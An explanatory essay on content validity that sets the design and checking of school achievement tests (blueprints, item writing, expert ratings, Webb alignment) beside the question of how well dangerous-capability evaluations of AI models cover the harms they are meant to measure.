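# Content validity in achievement tests and in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

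## What does it mean for a test to cover a domain?

A teacher can give a class a 40-question test and use each pupil's score to judge how much they learned in a year of algebra. Similarly, an AI company can give its new model a set of biology tasks, such as answering questions about viruses or finding errors in a laboratory protocol, and use the results to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both use performance on a few tasks to draw conclusions about a much larger number that they didn't test.

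Educational testers have spent about a century working out when that step is sound, and have named its parts. The *domain* is the full set of tasks or knowledge that the conclusion is about, in this case the year's algebra. An *item* is one question or task. A *blueprint*, or table of specifications, sets how many items (or what share of the score) each part of the domain receives. The algebra test's blueprint might assign 14 items to linear equations, 10 to functions, 10 to quadratics and 6 to exponents. *Content validity* is the degree to which the items are relevant to the domain and represent all of it.

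Relevance is easier to achieve than coverage. Forty well-written items on linear equations would all be relevant to a year of algebra, but a pupil who never understood quadratics could still get full marks. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick asked test developers to choose tasks that belong to the domain and that together cover every important part of it. "Important" can mean what people in the domain spend their time doing or what separates experts from everyone else, and Messick noted that these would usually lead to different tasks. A laboratory worker may spend most of the week on routine steps and show expertise only when a culture dies for no obvious reason.

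*Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) cites an older definition, from a 1956 paper by Lennon, that makes the inference clearer. Under this definition, a test has content validity to the extent that a test-taker's answers are a fair sample of the answers they would give across a whole universe of situations, real or hypothetical. The person interpreting the test decides which universe that is. A biosecurity official and a university lecturer could have different domains in mind for the same 100 biology items, and the items might cover one domain well and the other badly.

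The domain has to be defined in writing before anyone can judge how well a test covers it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond assign that judgment to independent panels of *subject-matter experts*, people who know the domain well enough to define it or to judge items. If part of the domain is too hard to measure, they expect the written definition to include that limitation.

### Leaving things out and letting things in

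The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), publishes the field's main reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, uses the word *construct* for the concept or characteristic that a test's developers set out to measure, such as mathematics achievement or anxiety. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out important parts of its construct. The chapter's example is an anxiety test that measures bodily reactions but not what people feel or think.

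The opposite fault is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which something outside the construct affects the scores. On an algebra test made of long word problems, pupils who read poorly score lower, however good they are at algebra. Messick called this irrelevant difficulty. He also described irrelevant easiness, in which clues in the format let people answer correctly without the ability being tested.

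An AI model's test score can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The two questions give different kinds of evidence about a person's knowledge of geography, because someone could pick Vientiane from the list without being able to recall it. A model's high score on a multiple-choice test leaves the same doubt about what it knows. A model can also score too low on a biology test for reasons unrelated to biology, for instance because the testers' software gives it no way to open a file. Testers guard against that through *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and training.

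Messick thought that every assessment has both faults to some degree. That seems right, so we learn little from finding one of them in a test until we work out how large it is and whether it raises or lowers the score.

### Content, criteria and appearances

Suppose the school uses its algebra test to decide who may take calculus. Experts can compare the items with the skills calculus requires, which gives *content evidence*. The school can also wait a year and check whether high scorers did better in calculus, which gives *criterion evidence*, a comparison of scores with a separately measured outcome. AERA, APA and NCME treat these as support for different claims, and strong support for one claim does not support the other. A test might predict calculus grades very well because diligent pupils do well on both, yet cover only half of the year's algebra.

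The most direct criterion for a test of weapons ability would be whether people who have the model succeed in building a weapon, but nobody is going to run that study. Where criterion studies are impossible, Messick advised relying more on the remaining evidence and arguing openly that it is enough. Anyone who tests a model for weapons ability is in roughly that position, so the content of the tasks matters a great deal.

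Face validity is distinct from content validity. It is the extent to which a test looks right to the people who take it or the officials who rely on it. A task set full of pathogen names will look like a test of weapons ability to most ministers and journalists. Batalis gives a subtler example. Some evaluations ask a model to spot errors that the evaluators planted in published laboratory protocols. This looks much like helping a user whose experiment has failed, and the two abilities may well overlap, but success at finding planted errors is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment.

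A consistent score doesn't show that a test covers its domain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out the same part of its construct.

### How validity came to belong to interpretations

In 1921 a committee of American educational researchers defined the problem of validity as finding out what a test measures. *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'* (Newton and Shaw, 2016) traces how the word's use changed after that. The first edition of the *Standards*, in 1954, tied validity to a test's aims, so some aims called for evidence of content validity and others for evidence of predictive validity. Testers came to speak of separate "validities", usually content, criterion and construct.

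Messick objected that people treated the three types of validity as substitutes for one another. A publisher whose expert panel approved the items could stop there, without asking what the scores meant. Messick proposed a single concept, construct validity, with content as one of six aspects. The other five concern the mental processes people use on the tasks, how the scoring fits the structure of the domain, how far results generalize, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores.

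The current *Standards*, from 2014, also treat validity as one thing. It is how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". What testers validate, then, is a reading of the scores for a purpose, and AERA, APA and NCME regard it as a plain error to call a test valid without naming one. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course is no evidence that it can judge their teachers. If a user reads scores in a way that the developer never supported, the user has to produce the evidence. (A joint committee is now revising the text, and AERA and NCME held sessions in 2026 to hear members' views.)

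The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* avoids the phrase "content validity" and refers instead to evidence based on test content. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond agree that, strictly speaking, only interpretations are valid or invalid, but they keep the old phrase because practitioners and the public understand it. They call the dispute one of nomenclature.

Researchers also disagree about what validity itself means, and Newton and Shaw describe the whole field as a standoff. Shepard (2016) defends the *Standards*' definition, arguing that people always design a test for some purpose and so should validate it for particular uses. To critics who find the definition too broad to work with, Shepard recommends Kane's method of writing out the claims behind an interpretation and checking the most critical ones. Borsboom and colleagues want a far narrower definition,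 under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this definition to HarmBench, an AI safety benchmark of how models respond to harmful requests, and starts with the question of whether a single tendency to decline such requests exists at all.

Lissitz and Samuelsen argued in 2007 for putting content first again. They held that a test's validity lies mainly in its content and construction, and they treated what the scores predict as a separate matter, which they called utility. *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to them, allows developers to interpret scores that narrowly if they label the test to match. Under this useful rule, a set of virology questions would be labeled "virology questions", and anyone who wanted to call it a test of weapons risk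 would need further evidence.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this line of argument to AI evaluation. They agree with Lissitz and Samuelsen that not every question about validity should be treated as one of construct validity, and they start from the claim that someone wants to make. The claim may be about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the evaluators measured what the claim is about or something else and, if something else, whether the result bears on the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. A claim needs more evidence the further its object is from what was measured.

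Salaudeen and colleagues' running example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving them is decent evidence that the model can do textbook exercises, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. For any claim, they require checking content validity and external validity (whether results hold in other settings). They also try the method on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which is evidence that they are relevant. The set may still leave out topics, so Salaudeen and colleagues recommend mapping the questions against the subject.

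The biology tasks from the weapons case are harder to defend under the same questions. The claim is about helping someone make a weapon, but the tasks measure something else, and linking the two depends on at least one construct that nobody has clearly defined. Such a claim can still be supported under the framework, but the burden falls on whoever makes it. That can include lawmakers. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

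### The vocabulary of dangerous-capability testing

A *dangerous-capability suite* is a set of evaluations meant to show whether an AI model could help cause severe harm in a given domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. No curriculum defines such a domain, so developers work from a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm, by what *route* (a sequence of steps leading to it), and which steps AI could make easier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes processes for developing threat models for severe harms. These models are further along in some domains than in others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, lists nuclear and radiological harm among the areas for which the company was still developing them.

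The threat model also helps determine what is irrelevant to a score. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet belong in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, in a weapons evaluation, a model's ability to explain a step in plain words is part of the danger if the attacker is a novice, but matters much less if the attacker is a trained virologist.

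A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's first policy also paired capability levels with safeguards. The company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

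Researchers can run a randomized trial to measure a model's *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other sources such as web search. These trials have content problems of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of the work that the model makes easier, and of scores that rise because AI-assisted answers are fluent or long.

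A model *passes* a dangerous-capability suite if the result shows no ability at or above the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Each pass applies to only one threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity, so the model passed only at the Critical level. Later in 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, which is neither a pass nor a finding that the model has those capabilities.

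The word "pass" therefore means nearly opposite things in the two settings. A pupil passes the algebra test by getting enough items right, so the school that records the pass is claiming that the pupil has an ability. But a developer that reports a pass on a dangerous-capability suite is claiming that the model lacks an ability, because a model passes by falling short on the tasks.

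## How do achievement-test writers turn content standards into items?

A school test usually starts from *content standards*, a published list of what pupils should know and be able to do by the end of a course. The list is too general to write questions from. One standard might be that pupils can solve quadratic equations, which leaves open how awkward the numbers may be and whether calculators are allowed. Test developers settle these details in stages. They define the domain in more detail, lay it out as a grid, and decide how much of the test to give each part. Then they specify, write and review the items, and choose a set that fits the grid.

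### From standards to a grid

A domain definition has to cover both the subject matter and what pupils do with it. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that tests samples of American pupils, separates the two in mathematics. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment and Item Specifications for the 2026 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* (2021) describes content with nouns, such as graphs and geometric figures, and practices with verbs, such as generalizing and representing.

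The educator Ralph Tyler put both dimensions into one table in 1949. Chatterji's *User-Centered Assessment Design* (2025) reproduces his table for a high school human biology course. The table has a row for each of five topics, including digestion and respiration, and a column for each of seven kinds of behavior, such as applying principles or interpreting data. Tyler marked 29 of the 35 cells and took test items from those. The six unmarked cells show which combinations the test leaves out, and these would be hard to work out from the questions alone.

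Many later grids use cognitive levels as their columns. In the 1950s the psychologist Benjamin Bloom distinguished six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes (2013), in *Classroom Test Construction*, suggest that teachers use only two, low and high, because sorting items into six is difficult and teachers are short of time. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond use three in a sample grid for a mathematics test: knowledge and comprehension; application; and analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

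### A blueprint for 40 algebra items

Fives and DiDonato-Barnes recommend giving each topic the same share of the test as it had of class time. Suppose a year of algebra took 140 lessons, with 49 on linear equations, 35 on functions, 35 on quadratics and 21 on exponents. Linear equations took 35% of the lessons, so they get 14 items on a 40-item test. Functions and quadratics get 10 items each, and exponents get 6.

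The teacher also decides that 30% of the items should test knowledge and comprehension, 45% application, and 25% the highest level. To get the number of items for each cell, the teacher multiplies the cell's two weights together and then by 40. For linear equations at the lowest level, that is 0.35 × 0.30 × 40 = 4.2 items. The table shows each result and the whole number the teacher chooses.

| Strand | Knowledge, comprehension (30%) | Application (45%) | Analysis, synthesis, evaluation (25%) | Total |
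|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations (35%) | 4.2 → 4 | 6.3 → 6 | 3.5 → 4 | 14 |
| Functions (25%) | 3.0 → 3 | 4.5 → 5 | 2.5 → 2 | 10 |
| Quadratics (25%) | 3.0 → 3 | 4.5 → 4 | 2.5 → 3 | 10 |
| Exponents (15%) | 1.8 → 2 | 2.7 → 3 | 1.5 → 1 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 10 | 40 |

If the teacher rounded every cell to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, the test would have 43 items. To get 40 without changing the totals, the teacher has to choose which halves to round down. Functions and quadratics have identical weights, but here quadratics gets the extra high-level item, perhaps because the class spent more time choosing between methods in that topic.

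Multiplying the weights also assumes that every strand has the same mix of levels. A teacher who taught exponents mainly as rules to memorize could instead fill in that row by hand, with more recall items there and fewer in the other rows.

Rounding distorts the balance of topics more on shorter tests. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes describe a 10-item test on a fifth-grade history unit that had 12 objectives and took 150 minutes to teach. The class spent five minutes on Benjamin Franklin's contributions to Philadelphia, which works out to a third of an item, so the teacher dropped that objective. The effects of the Great Awakening's sermons took twenty minutes, or 1.33 items, and the preacher George Whitefield took ten, or 0.67. Each got one item after rounding, although the first took twice as long to teach. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes accept this, since a test doesn't have to include every objective.

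A blueprint can also fix the subject of each item while leaving item writers some freedom over how demanding to make it. Smarter Balanced, an American testing organization, sets out a 15-item test on measurement and data for third graders in its *Mathematics Interim Assessment Blocks Fixed Form Blueprint* (2025). Four items are about time, liquid volume and mass, at either of two levels of demand ("depth of knowledge"), and two are about representing and interpreting data.

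### Where the weights come from

When developers round the number of items, the parts of the domain with small weights are the most likely to disappear, so it matters what the weights represent. Teachers testing their own class can weight each topic by the time they spent teaching it. NAEP's developers need another basis, because pupils across the country follow different curricula. The National Assessment Governing Board's policy requires it to define what each assessment measures and state the weight of each content area. The table gives the target percentages of items for mathematics in 2024 and 2026, which are the same in both years for grade 12.

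| Content area | Grade 4, 2024 | Grade 4, 2026 | Grade 8, 2024 | Grade 8, 2026 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number properties and operations | 40 | 45 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Measurement | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 with geometry |
| Geometry | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Data analysis, statistics and probability | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Algebra | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

An expert panel worked out the changes after looking at research on NAEP's validity and the balance of content in state tests, among other sources (National Assessment Governing Board, 2019). It chose to give more weight to number at grade 4 and less to measurement at grade 8. A review of state and national standards found that fourth graders weren't getting the chance to learn probability, so the developers moved those objectives to grade 8. One item that fourth graders took in 2013, about how many ways four friends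 can pair up for a ride, now falls under the grade 8 objectives.

Some of the panel's weights depend on judgments about what matters as well as on what schools teach most. At least a third of the grade 4 number items must be about fractions, which makes fractions at least 15% of the whole assessment. The National Assessment Governing Board cites both the emphasis on fractions in the early grades and research showing that early knowledge of fractions predicts success in high school mathematics. Someone who cared only about what fourth graders need for everyday life could reasonably choose a different number.

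Licensing examinations have to represent a job, so their developers usually begin with a *practice analysis*, a survey of how often practitioners do each task and how critical it is. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing oversees the licensing examination for registered nurses. For its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), researchers interviewed nurse leaders, convened an expert panel and surveyed newly licensed nurses about the frequency, importance and clinical-judgment relevance of a long list of activities. The researchers compared the answers with the panel's ratings and separately studied nurses who hadn't responded.

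They also calculated averages both for nurses in settings where an activity applies and for the whole group. The two can differ greatly because an activity such as helping with a birth might be routine for new nurses on maternity wards but very rare for other new nurses.

Weighting tasks by importance as well as frequency keeps rare emergencies in the examination. A nurse might take blood pressure 20 times in a shift and see one severe allergic reaction in a year. If the weights depended on frequency alone, the examination would have almost no items on severe allergic reactions, although a mistake in treating one could kill the patient.

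In its proposed test plan for 2026, NCSBN assigned 15–21% of items to management of care and 10–16% to safety and infection prevention and control. It kept the 2023 percentages but added some new activities. For item writers, NCSBN's *Report of Findings from the 2024 RN Nursing Knowledge Survey* (2025) identifies the knowledge new nurses need. NCSBN repeats that study every three years because practice changes. This approach depends on having practitioners to ask, and nobody can send a similar survey to people who make biological weapons.

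### Writing and reviewing the items

The grid specifies only that the algebra test needs four application items on quadratics. *Item specifications* add the detail that item writers need. For example, NAEP has an objective about ordering numbers at all three grades, and its specifications limit the kinds of number. Fourth graders order whole numbers, decimals and fractions, while irrational numbers appear only at grade 12. Calculators are not allowed on items that test fluency in computation, because a calculator would do the computation for the student. Allowing one in a multistep problem can keep arithmetic mistakes from hiding the skill being tested.

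Specifications also set requirements for the item pool as a whole. One grade 4 objective is for pupils to "interpret, explain, or justify" operations on whole numbers and to explain how the operations relate to one another. A single item can cover just one of these four targets, but the pool must include all four. Developers also label every item with its grade, main content area, practice, objective and format. The Governing Board admits that the main content area isn't always clear, since a problem can involve both geometry and algebra.

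Writers then have to write each item at the right cognitive level. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes compare two multiple-choice questions about colonial Maryland. The first asks why people settled there (it was a refuge for Roman Catholics). The second asks who would most want to settle there, and offers a Catholic from southern England, a debtor from an English prison, a tobacco planter and a French trapper. The topic and format are the same, but the second question requires pupils to apply what they know.

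An item's level doesn't depend only on its wording, however. Even an essay question on four causes of the Civil War requires only recall if pupils memorized "the four causes of the Civil War" from a textbook. Anyone classifying the question needs to know what the pupils have already seen.

Matching items to a blueprint seems to be the harder part of using one. *Using a Table of Specifications to improve teacher-constructed traditional tests* (2014) gave 53 undergraduates the materials for a teaching unit and asked them to build a classroom test. It randomly assigned some of them to learn how to use a table of specifications (a test blueprint) and gave the rest no particular strategy. Those who learned the method filled in their tables accurately, and their tests matched the unit's content better. However, they had trouble choosing items at the cognitive levels in the table, and their tests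 matched the kind of thinking in the unit no better than the other group's.

The experiment was small and tested undergraduates, so experienced teachers might do better. Still, it gives some reason to trust the rows of a completed blueprint more than its columns. An item writer can usually see that a question is about quadratics, but has to guess whether a pupil will reason through it or remember the answer.

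Reviewers next check the drafts for faults. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend that content experts check the items for accuracy and that measurement experts check how well the items follow the principles of item writing. Another review is meant to find material that could offend some groups or give them an unfair advantage. Developers then try the items on test-takers and analyze the responses, partly to find items that are disproportionately hard for one group. They can also have experts rate how well each item matches its place in the grid, and turn those ratings into a number.

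Reviews remove items, so a blueprint cell that had plenty of drafts can end up with too few items. If only two high-level quadratics items survive and the blueprint requires three, the developers must write another or depart from the blueprint. Real tests depart from their blueprints a little. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) administers NAEP, and its *Distribution of Mathematics Questions* (2025) compares the 2024 targets with the assessment that pupils took. Every content area was within three percentage points of its target. In grade 4, measurement made up 17% of the items against a target of 20%, and data analysis 12% against a target of 10%.

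### Giving different pupils different items

A pupil can answer only a limited number of questions in the time allowed. Frey, Hartig and Rupp (2009), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Booklet Designs in Large-Scale Assessments*, explain that large assessments need more items than that to cover their domains, so developers divide the items among several booklets. In NAEP's version, called *matrix sampling*, different samples of pupils take different samples of the items.

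NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* (2009) shows how the developers divide items among booklets using a balanced incomplete block (BIB) design. They sort the items into five blocks, A to E, and put two blocks in each booklet. Five blocks make ten different pairs, so there are ten booklets, starting with A and B, B and C, and C and D. Each block appears in four booklets, twice in first position and twice in second, so that pupils' tiredness affects all blocks equally.

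If 1,000 pupils took this test, 100 would get each booklet. Each pupil would answer two-fifths of the items, and 400 pupils would answer each block. For any two blocks, 100 pupils would answer both, so statisticians could calculate how performance on one relates to performance on the other.

NAEP uses more blocks than this. In 2011 NCES had ten blocks of mathematics items at each of grades 4 and 8, and each pupil took two, or a fifth of the pool. In 2017 the two blocks had 15 items each, according to Teachers College's *About NAEP*. Ten blocks can be paired in 45 ways, and NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* allows "partially balanced" designs, in which some pairs may appear less often than others. The assessment takes each pupil about an hour and a half on average.

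However, NAEP can't measure any one pupil's achievement well, because that pupil may have had an unusual selection of items. It reports results for the nation, states and some large districts, and the law doesn't allow scores for individual pupils or schools. Even a large pool of items doesn't cover everything. The Governing Board asks for broad coverage each year, but expects the assessment to cover every objective only over several years.

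### Rules that generate every item

Even with a detailed blueprint, someone still chooses the items. Chatterji compares a domain to the population in a survey, except that test developers select items by judgment rather than at random. They have no list of every possible item to draw from.

In the 1960s some researchers tried to make rules for writing items. Meisner, Luecht and Reckase (1993), in *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items*, trace the effort to complaints like Robert Ebel's in 1962 that constructing a test often seemed closer to art than to scientific measurement. In 1963 Wells Hively developed the *item form*, a fixed sentence with blanks and a rule for what can go in each blank. An example is "If _x + _ = _, then x = ?", where each blank can be any whole number from 2 to 20. Each of the three blanks has 19 possible values, so this one line generates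 19³ = 6,859 items.

Bejar and colleagues, in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, trace modern item templates back to this work, in which the rules describe every item that anyone could write for the domain. Test writers can therefore draw items at random from the full set. The testing company Caveon cites H. G. Osburn's 1968 argument that a score on items drawn this way is an unbiased estimate of the score on the full set.

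Hively, Patterson and Page (1968), in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*, applied the idea to arithmetic. According to Meisner and colleagues, whole tests built from the same item forms were nearly interchangeable, with equal averages and spreads of scores. But Hively and colleagues had "only moderate faith" that each individual form measured a single kind of skill, as it would need to for a teacher to diagnose what a pupil couldn't do.

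Durnin and Scandura identified a likely reason in 1973. Item forms group items by how they look, but items that look alike can require different skills. For example, the equation above generates 2x + 3 = 9, where x is 3, but also 5x + 4 = 6, where x is two-fifths, and 7x + 12 = 5, where x is −1. A pupil who has never worked with negative numbers might solve the first but not the third.

Arithmetic still suited the method, because a short rule can cover a whole type of problem and a computer can work out the answers. In 1983 Macready found that, for many precisely defined arithmetic domains, performance on a small sample of items could accurately predict performance on the rest. But most of the early research was limited to simple arithmetic.

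Meisner and colleagues wrote algorithms for harder material in the ACT, an American college admissions test. Their 16 algorithms covered pre-algebra to intermediate algebra, and each generated one item for each of eight test forms, for 128 items in all. About 426 students took each form. For ten of the algorithms, the eight items didn't differ significantly in difficulty, but for the other six they did.

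In one of the six, students had to find the sum of the two solutions of a quadratic equation. About 46% of students got the harder versions right and about 56% the easier ones. In the harder versions, such as x² + x − 12 = 0, the middle coefficient was 1, so it wasn't written. Perhaps students who knew how to get the sum from that coefficient overlooked it. The people who wrote the rule had no obvious reason to expect the difference.

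The rules also need checking. Meisner and colleagues illustrate the method with problems of the form (ax + b)(c) and give formulas for the correct answer and four plausible mistakes. Under their rule, c can be any whole number from 1 to 9, but when c is 1, three of the five answer choices are identical.

Meisner and colleagues chose topics for the ACT study partly because they suited algorithms, and didn't try to represent the full domain, so the study didn't show that rules could cover all of the test's mathematics. Hively, Maxwell and colleagues (1973), in *Domain-Referenced Curriculum Evaluation*, applied the approach to MINNEMAST, a mathematics and science curriculum, but a history teacher would struggle to apply it to the effects of the Great Awakening's sermons. A template could have blanks for the preacher and the colony, but someone would have to check the history behind each combination.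 The template would also cover only one kind of question about the sermons, and nobody has a rule that lists the other kinds.

Research on automatic item generation has continued with a narrower aim. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, study the generation of picture-based mathematics items in a large-scale assessment. Gierl and Lai (2013) use a medical licensing example to show that templates can work outside mathematics. A template like theirs can produce many versions of a clinical problem, but a medical expert still has to decide which problems to make templates for.

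## How do test developers check that items represent the standards?

Subject-matter experts can judge whether each item in a draft test is relevant to the domain and whether the items together represent all of it. They can judge relevance one item at a time. To judge representativeness, they have to compare the whole test with the definition of the domain and look for missing content.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe two common tasks for these experts. In a matching task, the experts choose the content area and cognitive level that they think each item measures, and the developers compare those choices with the blueprint. In a rating task, the experts know which objective each item is meant to measure and rate the fit from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very well"). Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend using at least ten experts.

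### Counting the experts who approve

In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to turn such opinions into a number. Lawshe was concerned with employment tests, which American civil rights law had put under new scrutiny. Each expert calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of the N experts call it essential, its *content validity ratio* is:

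(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is enough depends on which table of minimum values the developer uses. Lawshe's table, calculated by his colleague Lowell Schipper, gave the value an item had to reach before chance became an unlikely explanation for the agreement. The minimum for ten experts was 0.62, so an item with eight votes narrowly failed. Lawshe's article didn't explain the calculation, and Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, suspected mistakes in it. They calculated a minimum of 0.52, so the item would pass. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated a minimum of 0.80, which requires nine votes.

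The table compares the three sets of minimum values, with the number of votes an item needs in parentheses.

| Experts | Lawshe's table | Wilson and colleagues | Ayre and Scally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 (7) | 0.58 (7) | 0.75 (7) |
| 10 | 0.62 (9) | 0.52 (8) | 0.80 (9) |
| 20 | 0.42 (15) | 0.37 (14) | 0.50 (15) |
| 40 | 0.29 (26) | 0.26 (26) | 0.30 (26) |

This dispute is about arithmetic, and Ayre and Scally are right. Suppose each of ten experts tossed a coin instead of reading the item. Eight or more would call it essential 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time, just over the 5% that Lawshe allowed. Nine or more would do so about 1% of the time. Wilson and colleagues replaced these exact counts with a smooth curve and left out the usual correction for counts being whole numbers. With the correction, the curve gives 0.62 for ten experts, the same as Lawshe's table.

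An item can easily get more approval than a coin toss would give it, though, because it was written for an algebra test and most of the experts will probably approve of it. If an item passes, the developer can conclude little more than that a majority of people like those on the panel would support it.

Health researchers often use the *content validity index*. For a single item, it is the proportion of experts who rate the item relevant, usually by choosing one of the top two points on a four-point scale. If eight out of ten experts do so, the index is 0.8. For a whole test, the index is either the average of the item values or the proportion of items that every expert rated relevant. *The content validity index* (2006), a review of its use by nurse researchers, found that they often didn't say which version they had used.

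If all ten experts approve 30 of the algebra test's 40 items and nine approve each of the other items, the average approval rate is (30 × 1 + 10 × 0.9)/40 = 0.975, but the share of items with unanimous approval is 30/40 = 0.75. Some researchers also use the same name for the average of Lawshe's ratios, which would be 0.95 here if "approve" meant "call essential".

### A test with only relevant items

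All of these numbers describe items already on the test. Suppose the algebra course has eight objectives for quadratics: factoring, solving by factoring, completing the square, using the quadratic formula, graphing, finding a maximum or minimum, modeling a real situation, and choosing between methods. Of the test's ten quadratics items, four are on factoring, four are on solving by factoring, and two are on the quadratic formula.

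Ten algebra teachers could reasonably call every one of those items essential. Each item would then have a content validity ratio of 1 and a content validity index of 1, the highest possible scores, even though five of the eight objectives, including graphing, have no items. The scores don't reflect this gap because the teachers weren't asked what was missing.

Removing items can make this worse. If the test had one graphing item and only six of the ten teachers called it essential, a developer following Lawshe's table would drop it. The average rating of the remaining items would rise, but the test would no longer cover graphing.

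### Webb's four criteria

American states had to look for gaps more systematically after 1994, when a federal law required them to use tests aligned with their content standards. The education researcher Norman Webb developed a method for checking alignment that became the most popular one, and NCME's *Content Alignment in Standards based Educational Assessment Overview* (2025) still teaches it. In Webb's terms, a *standard* is a broad heading, such as quadratics, and an *objective* is a specific skill under it.

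A panel first agrees on how demanding each objective is, using four levels of *depth of knowledge*: recall, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking. Each panelist then independently matches every item to an objective and rates the item on the same four levels. *Webb Alignment Criteria* sets a minimum for each of four criteria.

| Criterion | Customary minimum for each standard |
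|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | At least six items |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | At least 50% of items are as demanding as their objectives, or more so |
| Range-of-knowledge correspondence | At least 50% of objectives have an item |
| Balance of representation | An index of at least 0.7 |

The reasons behind these numbers are not very strong. Webb estimated that if pupils took two equivalent six-item tests, about 63% would get the same result, mastery or non-mastery, both times. The 50% rule for depth is meant to stop pupils from passing on easy items alone. If three of six items are at the right level and a pupil needs four correct answers, at least one must come from those three.

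The balance index measures how evenly the items are spread over the objectives. If a standard's H items cover O objectives, and objective k has I items, the index is:

1 − ½ Σ |1/O − I/H|

The sum includes only objectives that have at least one item. On the quadratics test, three objectives have 40%, 40% and 20% of the items, compared with an even share of 33.3% each. The differences add up to about 0.27, and half of that is 0.13, so the index is 0.87. The test passes easily on balance because the calculation leaves out the five objectives with no items. It fails on range because only three of the eight objectives, or 37.5%, have an item.

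The developer can fix the range by replacing just one factoring item with a graphing item. Four of the eight objectives (exactly 50%) then have an item, and the balance index is still 0.80. If half of the items are demanding enough, the test now meets all four criteria, but it still has no items on completing the square, finding a maximum or minimum, modeling, or choosing between methods.

Webb allows states to set a stricter minimum for range, and never thought one test could cover everything. Forte writes in *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems* (2017) that Webb suggested giving different pupils different items, as NAEP does, but that earlier federal guidance prohibited this for state tests. Forte also says that federal education law has never required every standard to appear on the test.

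Forte also describes several ways to improve the method. Panels can report what share of the items match any standard, because a test could have six good items per standard and still contain others from outside the curriculum. They can also compare the items with the weights in the blueprint instead of treating an even spread as the ideal, since a state may have good reasons to give fractions more weight than graphs. That comparison works only if the blueprint is sound, so Forte says that somebody has to check the blueprint too.

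### What reviewers found in five states

Achieve, a nonprofit organization that advised states on standards, had a senior reviewer first check the test's blueprint, the developer's record of which item measures which objective. A panel then judged how well each item matched its objective in content and in the kind of thinking required, and discussed the test as a whole. Achieve rated range by the share of objectives with at least one item, counting 0.50 to 0.66 as acceptable and anything above 0.67 as good.

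*Benchmarking and Alignment of Standards and Testing* (Rothman, Slattery and colleagues, 2002) reports results for English and mathematics tests in five unnamed states. Most individual items matched their objectives well, but the average range scores went from 0.27 for one state's elementary English tests to 1.00 for another's middle and high school mathematics tests. Nine of the 29 averages were below 0.50.

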